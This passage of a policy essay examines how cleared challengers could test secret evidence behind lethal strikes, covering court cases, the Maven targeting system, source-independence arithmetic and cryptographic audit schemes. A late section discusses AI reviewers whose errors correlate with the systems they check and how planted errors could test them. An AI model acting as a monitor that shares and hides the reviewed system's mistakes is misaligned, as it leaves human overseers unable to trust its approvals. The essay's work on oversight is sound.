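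Vladeck's proposed damages claim would let relatives sue for a token sum after a strike. Cleared lawyers would read the secret evidence for them, as cleared lawyers already did for Guantánamo prisoners, and he suggested Congress might borrow from the Alien Terrorist Removal Court's rules on classified evidence. Judges would know what had happened and be under less pressure. He conceded that no award could make up for an unlawful killing, but hoped the prospect of a judgment would make future officials more careful. Congress would have to create the right to sue and override the government's usual defences, which it has not done.

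### Two men who said they were targets

In August 2010, Nasser al-Aulaqi sued for an order forbidding the US government to kill his son Anwar unless Anwar posed an imminent threat that only lethal force could stop. Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American-born preacher in Yemen, had publicly called for attacks on the West, and the government said he was helping al-Qaeda's branch there plan them. Newspapers, citing unnamed officials, had reported that he was on US target lists.

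In December 2010, Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the claim in *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama*. He began his opinion with a list of hard questions, including why the government needs a judge's approval to monitor a citizen abroad but, by its own account, not to kill him. Bates later advised Congress against a permanent advocate in the FISA court.

Bates held that the father had no right to sue on his adult son's behalf, and that the case raised political questions outside the courts' competence, a conclusion he called "somewhat unsettling". A judge would have had to assess how dangerous Anwar was, how closely his group was tied to al-Qaeda, and what other means might stop him. Bates agreed that judges handled sensitive intelligence in the Guantánamo cases, but there they were deciding whether detentions that had already taken place were unlawful.

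Anwar al-Aulaqi's family went to court both before and after an American drone killed him in September 2011. Two judges dismissed the claims without testing the evidence. The second claim sought damages from the responsible officials, and Judge Rosemary Collyer dismissed it in 2014 because no existing law allowed it.

Collyer later heard a claim that two journalists, Ahmad Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem, filed in March 2017. Zaidan, who worked for Al Jazeera, had found his name in leaked slides about SKYNET, a National Security Agency program that searched phone records for patterns typical of terrorist couriers. In June 2018 Collyer dismissed Zaidan's part of the case because being flagged by the program did not show that anyone had put him on a list of people to be killed.

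Kareem, an American who interviewed rebels in Syria, had no leaked document but said that five air strikes had narrowly missed him in the summer of 2016. He said one had destroyed a vehicle his team was using while he sat in another nearby. Collyer allowed his constitutional claims to proceed, including the claim that he should have had notice and a chance to respond.

The government offered to read anything Kareem wanted to submit about whether it should target him. He declined and asked to see the evidence it already had because, like K., the invented garage owner, he could not answer evidence that nobody would show him.

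The government then invoked the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of a civil case when disclosure would endanger national security. Like public interest immunity, the privilege excludes the material altogether, which sometimes ends the case. Kareem proposed that only the judge and security-cleared lawyers see the evidence, under the rules used for classified material in criminal trials. Judge Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused in *Kareem v. Haspel* in September 2019. A prosecutor must either disclose secret material that would help the defence or drop the charges, but Kareem was suing the government, and in a civil claim the privilege is absolute.

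Kareem would have had a better chance of having a cleared lawyer see the evidence if the government had charged him with a capital crime. Collyer read classified statements from the heads of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies explaining why the information had to stay secret, but nobody on Kareem's side could respond to them.

The appeals court decided the case without ruling on secrecy. Henderson (2021), in *Kareem v. Haspel*, held that Kareem had not plausibly alleged that the strikes were American or aimed at him. They happened in and around Idlib and Aleppo, where several armies were fighting and Russia, Iran and Turkey were also giving direct military help to one side or another. The ruling is understandable on the public facts, but Kareem was asking for the records that would show whether the United States had fired at him.

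### Cleared officers at Guantánamo

The United States has given people with security clearances a part in military detention cases, with very different results depending on their role. In 2004 the Pentagon set up tribunals of three officers to decide whether each prisoner at Guantánamo was an "enemy combatant". The prisoner had no lawyer. He had a personal representative, a military officer who could read the classified file. The representative was not allowed to be a lawyer and was not supposed to act as an advocate, and nothing the prisoner told him was confidential.

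Mark Denbeaux and colleagues at Seton Hall law school examined the records of about a hundred of these hearings in *No-Hearing Hearings* (2006). In 98 per cent, the representative made no comment on the tribunal's decision, although the rules allowed one. In 78 per cent, he had met the prisoner only once. The tribunals classified more than nine in ten of the prisoners as enemy combatants.

A silence rate of 98 per cent is hard to explain by the strength of the cases alone. The representative had security clearance and the file, but he had no duty to argue. Still, some prisoners may have had no good answer to the evidence, so a representative's silence does not prove that he failed.

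In 2008 the Supreme Court held that the tribunals were an inadequate substitute for a hearing before a federal judge. Security-cleared lawyers could now represent the prisoners, meet them, and read much of the secret evidence, though they could not repeat it to their clients. Judges ruled for the prisoners in most of the cases they decided over the next two years. But the judges were also independent and applied different rules from the tribunals, so the lawyers alone do not explain these rulings.

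Prisoners won far less often after the appeals court told judges to give the government's evidence more weight. In 2011 the court ruled in the case of Adnan Latif, a Yemeni who said he had travelled to Afghanistan for medical treatment. It held that judges must presume that an intelligence report accurately records what a prisoner said, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Judges could still doubt whether the prisoner had told the truth. But Latif's case depended largely on a report that his lawyers said was garbled, and they had few means of proving a mistake in interpreting or note-taking. The same presumption would badly weaken a challenger to a strike, who would often be looking for such errors.

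### Israel's investigations after the event

The Israeli Supreme Court gave the leading judgment on targeted killing in December 2006, in a case brought by the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel. The government argued that the courts should stay out of combat decisions. Aharon Barak, the court's recently retired president, disagreed and held that the lawfulness of each killing depends on its circumstances.

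Barak set conditions for attacking a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities. The army needs well-founded information about who he is and what he has done, and it bears a heavy burden of proof. It may not kill him if it can reasonably arrest him, and it must weigh the expected harm to bystanders. Afterwards, a thorough and independent investigation must examine whether the army identified the right person and why it attacked, and a court can review the results. *What's Wrong With Obama's Drone Policy*, in *The Nation*, cited the Israeli rule as a possible model for the United States.

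The judgment does not give the dead man's family a cleared lawyer in the investigation, or require anyone to argue against the intelligence. Its weaknesses became clearer in the inquiry into the killing of Salah Shehadeh, a Hamas commander. In July 2002 the Israeli air force dropped a one-ton bomb on the house in Gaza where he was staying, killing him and more than a dozen civilians. The government appointed a commission of inquiry in 2008, and it reported in 2011. Its members were a retired Supreme Court judge, who chaired it, a former general and a former security service official.

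The commission concluded that the harm to civilians had been disproportionate in hindsight. It blamed faulty intelligence about who was in and around the house, and found no grounds for prosecution. In *Rethinking Targeted Killings*, Krebs (2016) discusses the commission's deference to the security agencies as part of a wider problem of uncertain intelligence. Two of the three members had spent their careers in the institutions that planned such attacks. They would have understood the files quickly, but nobody on the commission was assigned to challenge the intelligence in them.

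### The strike on Reyaad Khan

On 21 August 2015 a Royal Air Force drone killed Reyaad Khan, a 21-year-old from Cardiff who had joined the Islamic State group in Syria. Britain had never before used a drone to kill a terrorist suspect outside a military campaign. The Prime Minister told Parliament that Khan had been planning attacks on Britain and that the strike was self-defence.

The Intelligence and Security Committee, nine members of Parliament who may read secret material, investigated the intelligence behind the strike. Because the strike was part of a continuing operation, the committee needed the Prime Minister's agreement, and he limited the investigation to the threat that Khan posed. The committee's *UK Lethal Drone Strikes in Syria* (2017) reports that members received two MI5 assessments of Khan and the 25 intelligence reports behind them, and questioned officials in January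 2016.

The committee had more to work with than many cleared reviewers get. It could compare MI5's conclusions with the original reports, and it asked the agencies how far they trusted their sources. The agencies answered that they had several reliable and direct sources. Other agencies had also reviewed MI5's assessments, and the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, a separate body, had validated them. The committee had no doubt that Khan was a very serious threat. He and an associate had recruited people online, sent them bomb-making instructions and suggested targets.

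But the 25 reports were the ones MI5 had based its conclusions on. A reviewer looking for evidence that MI5 had overlooked would also have needed the rest of the file. Nobody, including the committee, had the job of arguing Khan's side.

The government refused to show the committee the submissions on which ministers had based their decision, saying they contained nothing more about the threat. Without them, the committee could not tell how ministers had concluded that Khan's activities amounted to an "armed attack" or that an attack was imminent. It suspected, but could not confirm, that ministers had been less concerned about one particular plot than about plots the agencies might miss.

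The government also withheld the material on targeting and on the risk to other people. The strike killed two other men in Khan's vehicle, and the Prime Minister had called both Islamic State fighters. In its statement on the report, the Intelligence and Security Committee (2017) said there seemed to be unanswered questions about how officials had assessed that risk. It feared that nobody would ever examine these questions, because the parliamentary committee responsible for defence might not be allowed to see the intelligence. According to the BBC's *'Lack of transparency' over drone strike, committee finds*, the government answered that disclosure would have gone beyond what the two sides had agreed.

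The committee finished its report in December 2016 but did not receive the agencies' requests for deletions until the following April. Six days later the Prime Minister called an election. To publish before Parliament dissolved, the committee had to accept every deletion without argument. The published report therefore leaves out nearly all the details of the intelligence that persuaded the committee.

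### The Afghanistan inquiry

British special forces killed four Afghans during a raid on 16 February 2011 and four more on 18 October 2012. An inquiry under Sir Charles Haddon-Cave, a Court of Appeal judge, is examining these and other raids between mid-2010 and mid-2013 to decide whether there is credible information that any of the killings were unlawful. It can make findings of fact but cannot convict anyone or award damages.

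In closed hearings in 2024, the inquiry heard from some of the people who had held key posts in the special forces and had doubted the official accounts of the raids at the time. It held more closed hearings in the summer of 2025. The inquiry has also obtained evidence beyond the documents that the Ministry of Defence gave it. Witnesses had alleged that someone erased a special forces server to obstruct an earlier police investigation, and the ministry had told the inquiry that no back-up drives existed. *Chair's update* (Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan, 2025) reports that the inquiry located some back-up drives, which hold terabytes of data, and seized them with help from the military's serious crime investigators.

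No special advocate could have done that, though the search came more than ten years after the raids.

The dispute over access began with witnesses who wanted protection from their own side. Their evidence includes an account of a person being shot in the head while asleep. In June 2025 Haddon-Cave ruled that they could testify at "Green" hearings, which are more restricted than his other closed hearings. Only essential inquiry staff and about ten senior civilian decision-makers at the Ministry of Defence, with their legal advisers, could attend or read the evidence. He thought the restrictions were necessary to hide the witnesses' identities and ensure that they testified.

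The ruling excluded a former senior commander in Afghanistan known as Witness IIA126, along with the government-funded legal team that represented him and most of the roughly 150 other military witnesses. He fears that the inquiry may criticise him based on evidence he has never seen, and that a prosecution might follow. His lawyers asked for three of them to attend under strict conditions, pointing out that they had security clearance, but Haddon-Cave refused. The hearings had ended by 4 August 2025, within weeks of the commander's application to the High Court.

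Solicitors Journal's *Witness IIA126 v Chair of Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan* describes how Mrs Justice Steyn enabled the court to consider the secret material. That November she made a declaration under the 2013 Act on her own initiative for information that could damage national security. For other sensitive material, such as the witnesses' identities, she used the common-law power recognised in *Haralambous*. Special advocates now act in the court case for the commander and the bereaved Afghan families, who cannot attend any of the inquiry's closed hearings.

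The commander's advocates supported his requests for more disclosure. In August 2026 the High Court refused his request for details of the arrangements under which the ministry's lawyers received the Green evidence, because he already knew enough about them to make his argument. It also decided that the remaining closed material must stay secret from him and his lawyers. The court has yet to hear his main claim that excluding them was unfair.

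These advocates are therefore testing the secrecy of the evidence and the fairness of the inquiry's procedure, rather than whether the killings were lawful. The inquiry's neutral counsel are mainly responsible for testing the witnesses' accounts of the raids. The case also shows that clearance does not guarantee access. The commander's lawyers were cleared to read secrets, but the inquiry still would not let people acting for military witnesses learn who was accusing their colleagues.

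### The boat strikes

In September 2025 the American military began attacking boats that the government said were carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and later in the eastern Pacific. By the end of the year it had killed more than a hundred people. President Donald Trump told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, and Justice Department lawyers defended the strikes in a classified opinion. Officials released videos of boats exploding and said they had intelligence identifying the people on board as traffickers, but they did not publish it.

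Military commanders and their lawyers were best placed to object before a strike. In November 2025 NBC News reported that the senior lawyer at Southern Command, which oversees operations in the region, had doubted the strikes' legality and that more senior officials had overruled him. His job was to advise the command, not to speak for the people on the boats, and he had no veto. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025, which probably discouraged others from objecting. Members of Congress later questioned officials and watched unreleased video of the first attack, in which a second strike had killed two survivors.

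Two men survived another attack in October 2025. The United States sent one home to Ecuador and the other to Colombia, and Ecuador released its citizen because prosecutors had no evidence that he had committed a crime there. That does not prove his innocence, since the American military may have had intelligence that it did not share. If the United States had detained the men, they could have asked a federal judge to review the evidence, and lawyers with security clearances might then have read it.

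## What would a cleared challenger need to test an automated recommendation?

A lawyer reviewing the case for a strike in 2011 would mostly have read reports written by people. Today much of the file may be software output, and a cleared challenger would need access and skills that special advocates do not normally have to test it.

The American military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. Every US combatant command uses it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes what a user sees. The system puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other intelligence on one map. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets.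 Once the user picks one, the software ranks the forces that could strike it, and the user can order the strike on the same screen. Language models answer questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action.

Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. In earlier exercises, about 20 people using it matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. These figures measure only speed and staffing. CSIS thinks the software can save time without making the analysis less rigorous, but *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) argues that there is no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm.

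Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, produced with the AI Now Institute, describes a fictional case based on technology that militaries already use. An analyst is watching a disused community centre when a phone enters the area and sends a text message. Software translates the message from a regional dialect, and the words "launching soon" set off an emergency procedure. The phone is registered to a 30-year-old called Christo. An algorithm has given him a risk score of seven out of ten, and the military treats anyone who scores seven or more as a member of the opposing army.

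The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, which includes two Facebook posts, six calls to members of the opposing army, and three trips near one of its bases. The analyst skips part of it and confirms the score, and the system writes a report for the commander. Airwars, which records civilian harm, chose a case that shows the technology at its worst, but the commander's position is realistic. On paper, the report reflects an analyst's judgment, although the analyst mostly deferred to the score.

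The approver may see even less than that. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports that parts of Palantir's software can be automated to the point where a person only approves the target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier gave the approval on a phone or tablet. According to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control".

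### The double black box

K.'s advocate faced one kind of secrecy, and her clearance let her read the informant's report. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in her book *The Double Black Box* (2025) that artificial intelligence adds another kind. In a podcast about the book (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), she explained that the outer box is the secrecy around national security work and the inner box is the AI model, because even its designers struggle to explain how it gets from its inputs to its conclusion.

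*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) uses "shallow opacity" for cases where a system's operators could explain a result but choose not to. A security clearance can overcome that kind of opacity, but it does not help a challenger when the operators do not know the explanation either.

A cleared challenger could ask the system to explain its recommendation, but Deeks warns that the explanation may be made up, however sensible it sounds. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) also points out that models built to be "explainable" can be as opaque in practice as those that are not. Alan Rozenshtein, who interviewed Deeks, objected that people also invent reasons for what they did, sometimes without knowing it. Deeks agreed, but said Congress can keep questioning an official until the answers make sense, which might be harder with a machine. A challenger cannot cross-examine a model as she would an intelligence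 officer, but she could run the model again with different evidence, which is impossible with an officer.

In the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from the book, Deeks also worries that the government's own lawyers will struggle to trace the data used to train a model, especially if a contractor trained it, and to know which factors the model weighs. Engineers make many of those choices, so power moves to them from lawyers and policymakers. She calls one result "double unaccountability". Secrecy already makes it hard to find out which agency made a mistake, and AI makes it unclear who is to blame for an error in the software.

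Deeks's remedies mostly concern Congress. She would require the president to approve high-risk uses of AI, as presidents already do for covert action, and to notify Congress. Handrinos (2026), in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*, reports that Deeks was still recommending this in a spring 2026 lecture. She also looks to allies, technology companies and government lawyers, because they sometimes see secret activity and have some leverage over the executive. Deeks (2020) had already argued in *Secrecy Surrogates* that such little-noticed surrogates deserved more attention. A cleared challenger would be a surrogate assigned to test automated recommendations.

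Deeks expects little from the courts, but thinks FISA judges could press the government when it relies on AI to show probable cause. Deeks suggests that they demand the model's training data, parameters and error rates. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, doubts that they would, but points out that Congress could require the government to supply them. That would help a challenger too, although error rates only describe how a system performs in general, and the approver has to decide about one man.

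### Tracing the evidence

A cleared challenger would have at least five tasks in testing the case against one man. No statute assigns these tasks to a special advocate or an amicus, so the list is a proposal based on what could go wrong.

| Task | Access needed | Expertise needed | Do special advocates or amici have it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace each input to its origin | Original recordings, images and reports, and a log of what software did to them | Intelligence analysis, languages | Partly: advocates get relevant documents, and amici get what the judge considers relevant |
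| Look for shared sources | Source identities or code numbers from every agency involved | Intelligence analysis, statistics | Only if the papers they receive reveal it |
| Search for exculpatory material | Databases the system used and those it did not | Intelligence analysis, local knowledge | No, they depend on the government to search |
| Rerun without an input | A preserved copy of the system and its data | Data science | No |
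| Compare model versions | Earlier and later models, with test results | Machine learning | No |

In Christo's case, the challenger would start with the text message. The analyst could see the original but did not speak the dialect, and the duty translator was unavailable. A dialect speaker might find that "launching soon" referred to a shop. The challenger would then ask whether Christo was using the phone registered in his name.

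*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) explains why such tracing is difficult. Military systems often have several layers, and a user needs to understand each layer and how they work together. For example, an image model might correctly label a truck, while a later program wrongly treats every truck at that address as military. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, would require each recommendation to include a justification traceable to the data sources consulted. This would be a good start, but some of the sources consulted may have had no effect on the result.

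### Two reports or one?

Suppose the odds that a particular man is a combatant are 1 to 20, or about 5 per cent, before any intelligence about him arrives. Two reports then name him. Each report is ten times more likely to name a man if he is a combatant than if he is not.

If the reports are independent, each multiplies the odds by ten, so the odds rise from 1:20 to 10:20 and then to 100:20, a probability of 83 per cent. If both reports come from the same intercepted call, the second adds no information and the odds stay at 10:20, a probability of 33 per cent.

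The same calculation works with people. If 100 of 2,100 men are combatants and the rest are civilians, a report that names half of the combatants and one in twenty of the civilians names 50 combatants and 100 civilians. A second, independent report also names 25 of those 50 combatants but only 5 of those 100 civilians, so 25 of the 30 men named twice are combatants. If the second report instead copies the first, it names the same 150 men, 100 of whom are civilians.

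A challenger who sees only a summary saying that two reports identify the man cannot tell whether the right figure is 83 or 33 per cent. If the second report were a copy in half of all cases, about 42 per cent of the men named twice would be combatants, not the 58 per cent that averaging the two figures would give. If it were a copy in just one case in ten, the figure would still fall from 83 to about 65 per cent. Even a few copies have a large effect because a copy repeats all of the first report's mistakes about civilians, while an independent report repeats only one in twenty.

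The starting odds matter too. At 1 to 200, even two independent reports would leave the odds at 1 to 2. A risk score out of ten doesn't show where the starting figure came from, so a challenger should ask who chose it and whether it is based on the district where the man lives or on somewhere with many more combatants.

Pieces of evidence can also share a source in less obvious ways than by repeating the same report. In the Airwars story, the intercepted text and the six phone calls both depend on Christo being the person who used the phone. If he had lent it to a cousin, both would be wrongly attributed to him. The evidence of the trips near the military base came from hacked security cameras, so it would be better corroboration, provided the software recognised the right man.

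Even inside government, secrecy makes it harder to check whether two reports come from the same source. As Deeks told Rozenshtein and colleagues, officials get access according to what they need to know, so a lawyer cleared for nuclear secrets may not be cleared for counterterrorism. Two agencies might run the same informant under different names, and a challenger cleared by only one of them would count him as two sources. The agencies could give each source a shared code number, which would let her see that both names refer to one person without learning who he is. But someone with access to both agencies' files would first have to match the names.

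### What the system left out

On 28 February 2026 an American missile hit a primary school in Minab, in south-eastern Iran. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war. According to a news report quoted in *Analyst's Missed Remark Surfaced in Iran School Strike Probe* (LampLighter, 2026), the strike killed about 120 children, and investigators found that an analyst's remarks had been missed and that American intelligence systems were not connected to one another.

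*Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (E. Pluribus Unum, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's reporting that an analyst noticed in 2019 that a site listed as an Iranian naval facility was really a school. The analyst reportedly recorded this in a tool that did not feed the official target database. In *CNN*, an article for HuffPost Greece, Σγούρδου (2026) relays CNN's report that military personnel had also ignored warnings about old entries in the database. These accounts do not establish that AI selected the school, but software that relied on the official database would have lacked the analyst's correction.

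A challenger could have traced every item in the official file and found nothing wrong, because the analyst's note was somewhere else. She would have needed to search other databases for the building, and perhaps check public maps and photographs. Special advocates cannot make such searches, and officials who honestly searched only the official database would also have missed the note.

If the target is a person, the same search would cover reports an agency rejected, earlier cases of mistaken identity, and people with similar names. It would also cover evidence that never reached the model because someone considered it irrelevant. A language model could help with the reading, but a person would have to choose which databases to open and have the authority to open them.

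### Running the recommendation again

Under the 2013 Act, judges can decide a case without a document that the government refuses to disclose. A challenger could test an automated system in a similar way, by removing a document and seeing what the system recommends without it.

To test the recommendation, the challenger would have to remove the original source of the evidence along with every report that relies on it. Suppose two reports about a man come from the same intercepted call, but the software treats them as independent and puts the chance that he is a combatant at 83 per cent. Removing one report lowers the figure to 33 per cent, while removing the call lowers it to the starting figure of about 5 per cent. A system that needs only one supporting report could be even more misleading, because deleting either report alone would change nothing and the recommendation would seem well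 supported.

According to Oliverio, Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, told the September 2026 hearing that small changes in the inputs to a statistical system can produce substantially different outputs. He also said that it can be difficult to reconstruct later how a complex system reached a recommendation. The challenger would therefore need a copy of the system and its data preserved from the time of the recommendation, and she should run each test more than once. If changing one input greatly changed the output, that would show that the recommendation depends heavily on that input, but not whether the input is true.

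She should also run the case on other versions of the model, because a software update can change the result even when the evidence stays the same. The Pentagon had particular reason to expect such a change in 2026. Anthropic's model Claude had supplied Maven's language features, but the company refused to drop contract limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to CSIS, the Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, requiring contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the label in court. A replacement model might summarise the same file differently.

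Deeks describes an experiment that shows how much such choices can matter. Lisa Shay, who taught at West Point, and her colleagues asked 52 programmers, in three groups, to write software that would enforce a speed limit. One group followed the letter of the law, another its intent, and the third a detailed specification. When tested on the same driving records, the three groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets. Deciding whether someone is taking part in hostilities requires far more judgment than applying a numerical speed limit.

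If two versions of the model disagree about a man, the challenger still does not know which is right, but the approver should learn that they disagree. The developer's test results might help explain why, for example by showing that the newer model makes fewer mistakes in the relevant dialect. Few lawyers could do this work alone, and many officials could not check it. Deeks cites a commission created by Congress whose government interviewees freely admitted that they did not understand basic AI concepts. The challenger would probably have to be a small team, including at least an intelligence analyst and an engineer, and people with those skills and clearance are already scarce.

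### Who could stand in for the target?

A well-chosen question might have led K. to his hospital letter, but nobody can question the target of a planned strike without warning him. He might then run, attack sooner, or work out who informed on him. If the intelligence is wrong, he may be the only person who knows it.

An incident in Syria shows what gets lost. One night in October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the Islamic State leader, in the village of Barisha. Shabibi reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, known as Barakat. He later told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from work at an olive press, and had stopped to buy coffee. The military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second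 review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

Someone who knew the area could have told the military that late October is the olive harvest, when labourers may well be driving home after dark. That would have made an ordinary explanation more likely, though it would not have shown who was in this vehicle. The commander had no time to consult such a person during the raid, so local knowledge would have had to reach the system or the commander beforehand, perhaps as a map warning about farm traffic.

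Civilian-harm analysts could add knowledge of how earlier strikes went wrong. They might know that a certain model often mistakes farm equipment for weapons, or that several past errors began with a borrowed phone. But they need records to learn from. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises the British Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm while it plans more automated targeting. Without those records, neither developers nor a challenger can find out how often the software has been wrong.

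A standing opposing team would bring these people together to build the best case that the target is a civilian. It could keep a file of past mistakes and learn which agencies' reports tend to overlap. In K.'s case, the team might have thought to check hospital admissions for 4 March, if the government could lawfully do so. Its members would still have to guess what he might say, and if he had spent the day alone at home, they would have nothing to find. A permanent team might also grow used to approving cases, so it would need some members from outside the targeting organisation.

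### Sealed records and mathematical proofs

Cryptography could help people outside a secret process check parts of it. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park) proposed using it to make secret laws more accountable. The later *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to electronic surveillance in the United States, where many cases are sealed and companies are often forbidden to tell users about them. One judge had suggested publishing a cover sheet with a few facts about each case. Frankle and colleagues wanted the public to be able to check more than that without exposing an investigation.

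The scheme proposed by Frankle and colleagues relies on commitments. A court runs an order through a mathematical function and publishes the short code that comes out. The code does not reveal the order, but an altered version of the order will not match it. Police and technology companies publish codes for their own actions too. They can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that their actions are consistent with the order without revealing either. Another technique lets courts add up national statistics without revealing their individual figures. Frankle and colleagues showed that the scheme could run efficiently at the scale of the federal courts, and that officials could adjust how much each proof reveals.

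Adapting the scheme to targeting would go beyond its original tests. Before a strike, the agency would publish a code computed from the evidence, the model version and the model's recommendation. An inspector who later opened the file could check it against the code to confirm that nobody had changed it. The agency might also prove to a challenger that two reports have different source numbers, without showing her either number.

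That proof would be reliable only if the numbering was correct. If two agencies had given the same informant different numbers, the proof would show two sources where there was one. Commitments would make it harder to alter an email after the event, as the FBI lawyer did in the Carter Page case. They would not help if a document was false when it was written, or if a note never entered the file, as happened with the one about the Minab school.

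Later researchers have extended such proofs to AI models. *zkLLM* (2024), by Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang, describes a way to prove that a particular language model produced a particular output without revealing the model's parameters. Producing the proof took less than 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. That is too slow for an analyst with three minutes, but would be fast enough for a decision to add a name to a target list. The proof would show that the agency had used the model it claimed to use, but not that the model's output was correct.

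### Could another AI do the reviewing?

The pace of modern targeting makes an AI reviewer tempting. Spending just three hours on each of the 1,000 targets struck on the first day of the war with Iran would take 375 people, each working an eight-hour shift. A model could read each file in minutes, in several languages, and compare it with thousands of others. It would need approval to run on classified networks, which takes considerable work, but by spring 2026 SpaceX, OpenAI and Google had agreed to provide their technology on those networks.

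A reviewer is much less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the system it reviews. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On questions with four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

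In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as their abilities improved. Neither paper tested targeting, and newer models have replaced the ones they studied. Still, a military should not assume that a reviewing model is independent just because it comes from a different company.

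A reviewer that shares the first system's errors gives weaker confirmation than an independent one, much as a copied intelligence report does. Suppose a recommendation has a one in three chance of being right, and an AI reviewer approves 90 per cent of correct recommendations. If it also approves 10 per cent of wrong ones, its approval raises that chance to 82 per cent. If it shares many of the first system's errors and approves 45 per cent of wrong ones, its approval raises the chance to only 50 per cent, yet the person relying on it would see the same approval in both cases.

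An AI reviewer's objections are easier to use than its approval. If it flags that two documents describe the same phone call, or that an old note identifies the building as a school, a person can open the documents and check. The military could therefore use a model to search for specific problems and leave the judgment to the human challenger. It should also give the model material the first system did not use, including the original recordings and other databases.

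The military could measure how well this works by planting errors in old or invented files. Some files would present one intercept as two reports, and others would omit a document that clears the target. If the reviewer missed the same errors as the targeting system, its approval would be weak evidence that a recommendation was sound, whichever company had made the reviewer.

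## Could a challenger's objection stop the use of force?

In every model, from special advocates to the proposed drone courts, the challenger is a cleared outsider who can only try to persuade whoever makes the decision. If she discovers that two intelligence reports describe the same phone call, she still has to get someone else to act on it. A government that wanted her objection to stop a strike would have to give her a veto.

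Surveillance law in Britain and France comes closer to providing a veto, because independent judges can stop ministers from tapping a phone. Both countries publish figures on how often reviewers object, but neither system covers the use of force.

### Who has to persuade whom?

In the earlier example, two reports name a man as a combatant. The software calculates an 83 per cent chance that they are right, but the challenger suspects that the second report copies the first, which would lower the chance to 33 per cent. The agency says the reports have different sources but will not show her the records behind the second one.

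If the challenger can only advise, the approver may still order the strike after receiving her note. She has to prove her suspicion without the agency's records, so the agency does best by withholding them.

A challenger's objection could suspend the strike until a second official or a judge rules on the objection. The agency would then have to convince someone who had not asked for the strike, and failing to answer the objection would only prolong the delay.

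An exclusion rule, adapted from the 2013 Act's sanction for withholding documents, would require the approver to ignore the second report and base the decision on the 33 per cent figure. The rule would not help if the agency had shown her everything and they disagreed about what it meant.

With a full veto, she could simply refuse. The agency would have to convince her and could not appeal to anyone else.

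| Design | Who has to persuade whom | If the doubt remains |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The challenger must persuade the approver | The strike can go ahead |
| Objection that suspends the strike | The agency must persuade a second official or a judge | The strike does not go ahead |
| Exclusion rule | The agency must show the challenger its evidence or make its case without it | The approver decides on what is left |
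| Full veto | The agency must persuade the challenger | The strike does not go ahead |

A full veto would also change the challenger's job. A special advocate can argue one side as hard as she can because a judge will weigh what she says. If her objection were final, she would have to weigh both sides herself. She might block every strike that anyone could argue against, or she might stop raising points she found only fairly convincing. If her objection only suspended the strike, she could keep arguing one side, but a second decision-maker who does not work for the approver would be needed.

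### The double lock

British ministers cannot normally issue a warrant to intercept someone's communications until a senior judge, called a Judicial Commissioner, has approved it. Officials call this the double lock. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions that the warrant is necessary and proportionate. The commissioner asks, as in judicial review, whether the decision was lawful and reasonable, and must also take enough care over privacy. A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons. The minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the system, to decide.

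This is a real veto, but its holder is not a challenger, and nobody in the process has the job of arguing for the target. The standard of review may also be too lenient for a strike, because a minister can reasonably believe something false.

In an emergency, the minister can issue the warrant before a commissioner approves it, but a commissioner must review it by the end of the third working day. If the commissioner refuses approval, the warrant ends and officials must stop acting under it as soon as they reasonably can. The commissioner can also order them to destroy what they collected.

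Commissioners rarely refuse applications. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records that they refused one of the 3,059 interception warrants they considered and eight of the 3,036 warrants for hacking phones and computers. Across all the powers they review, they refused 13 applications.

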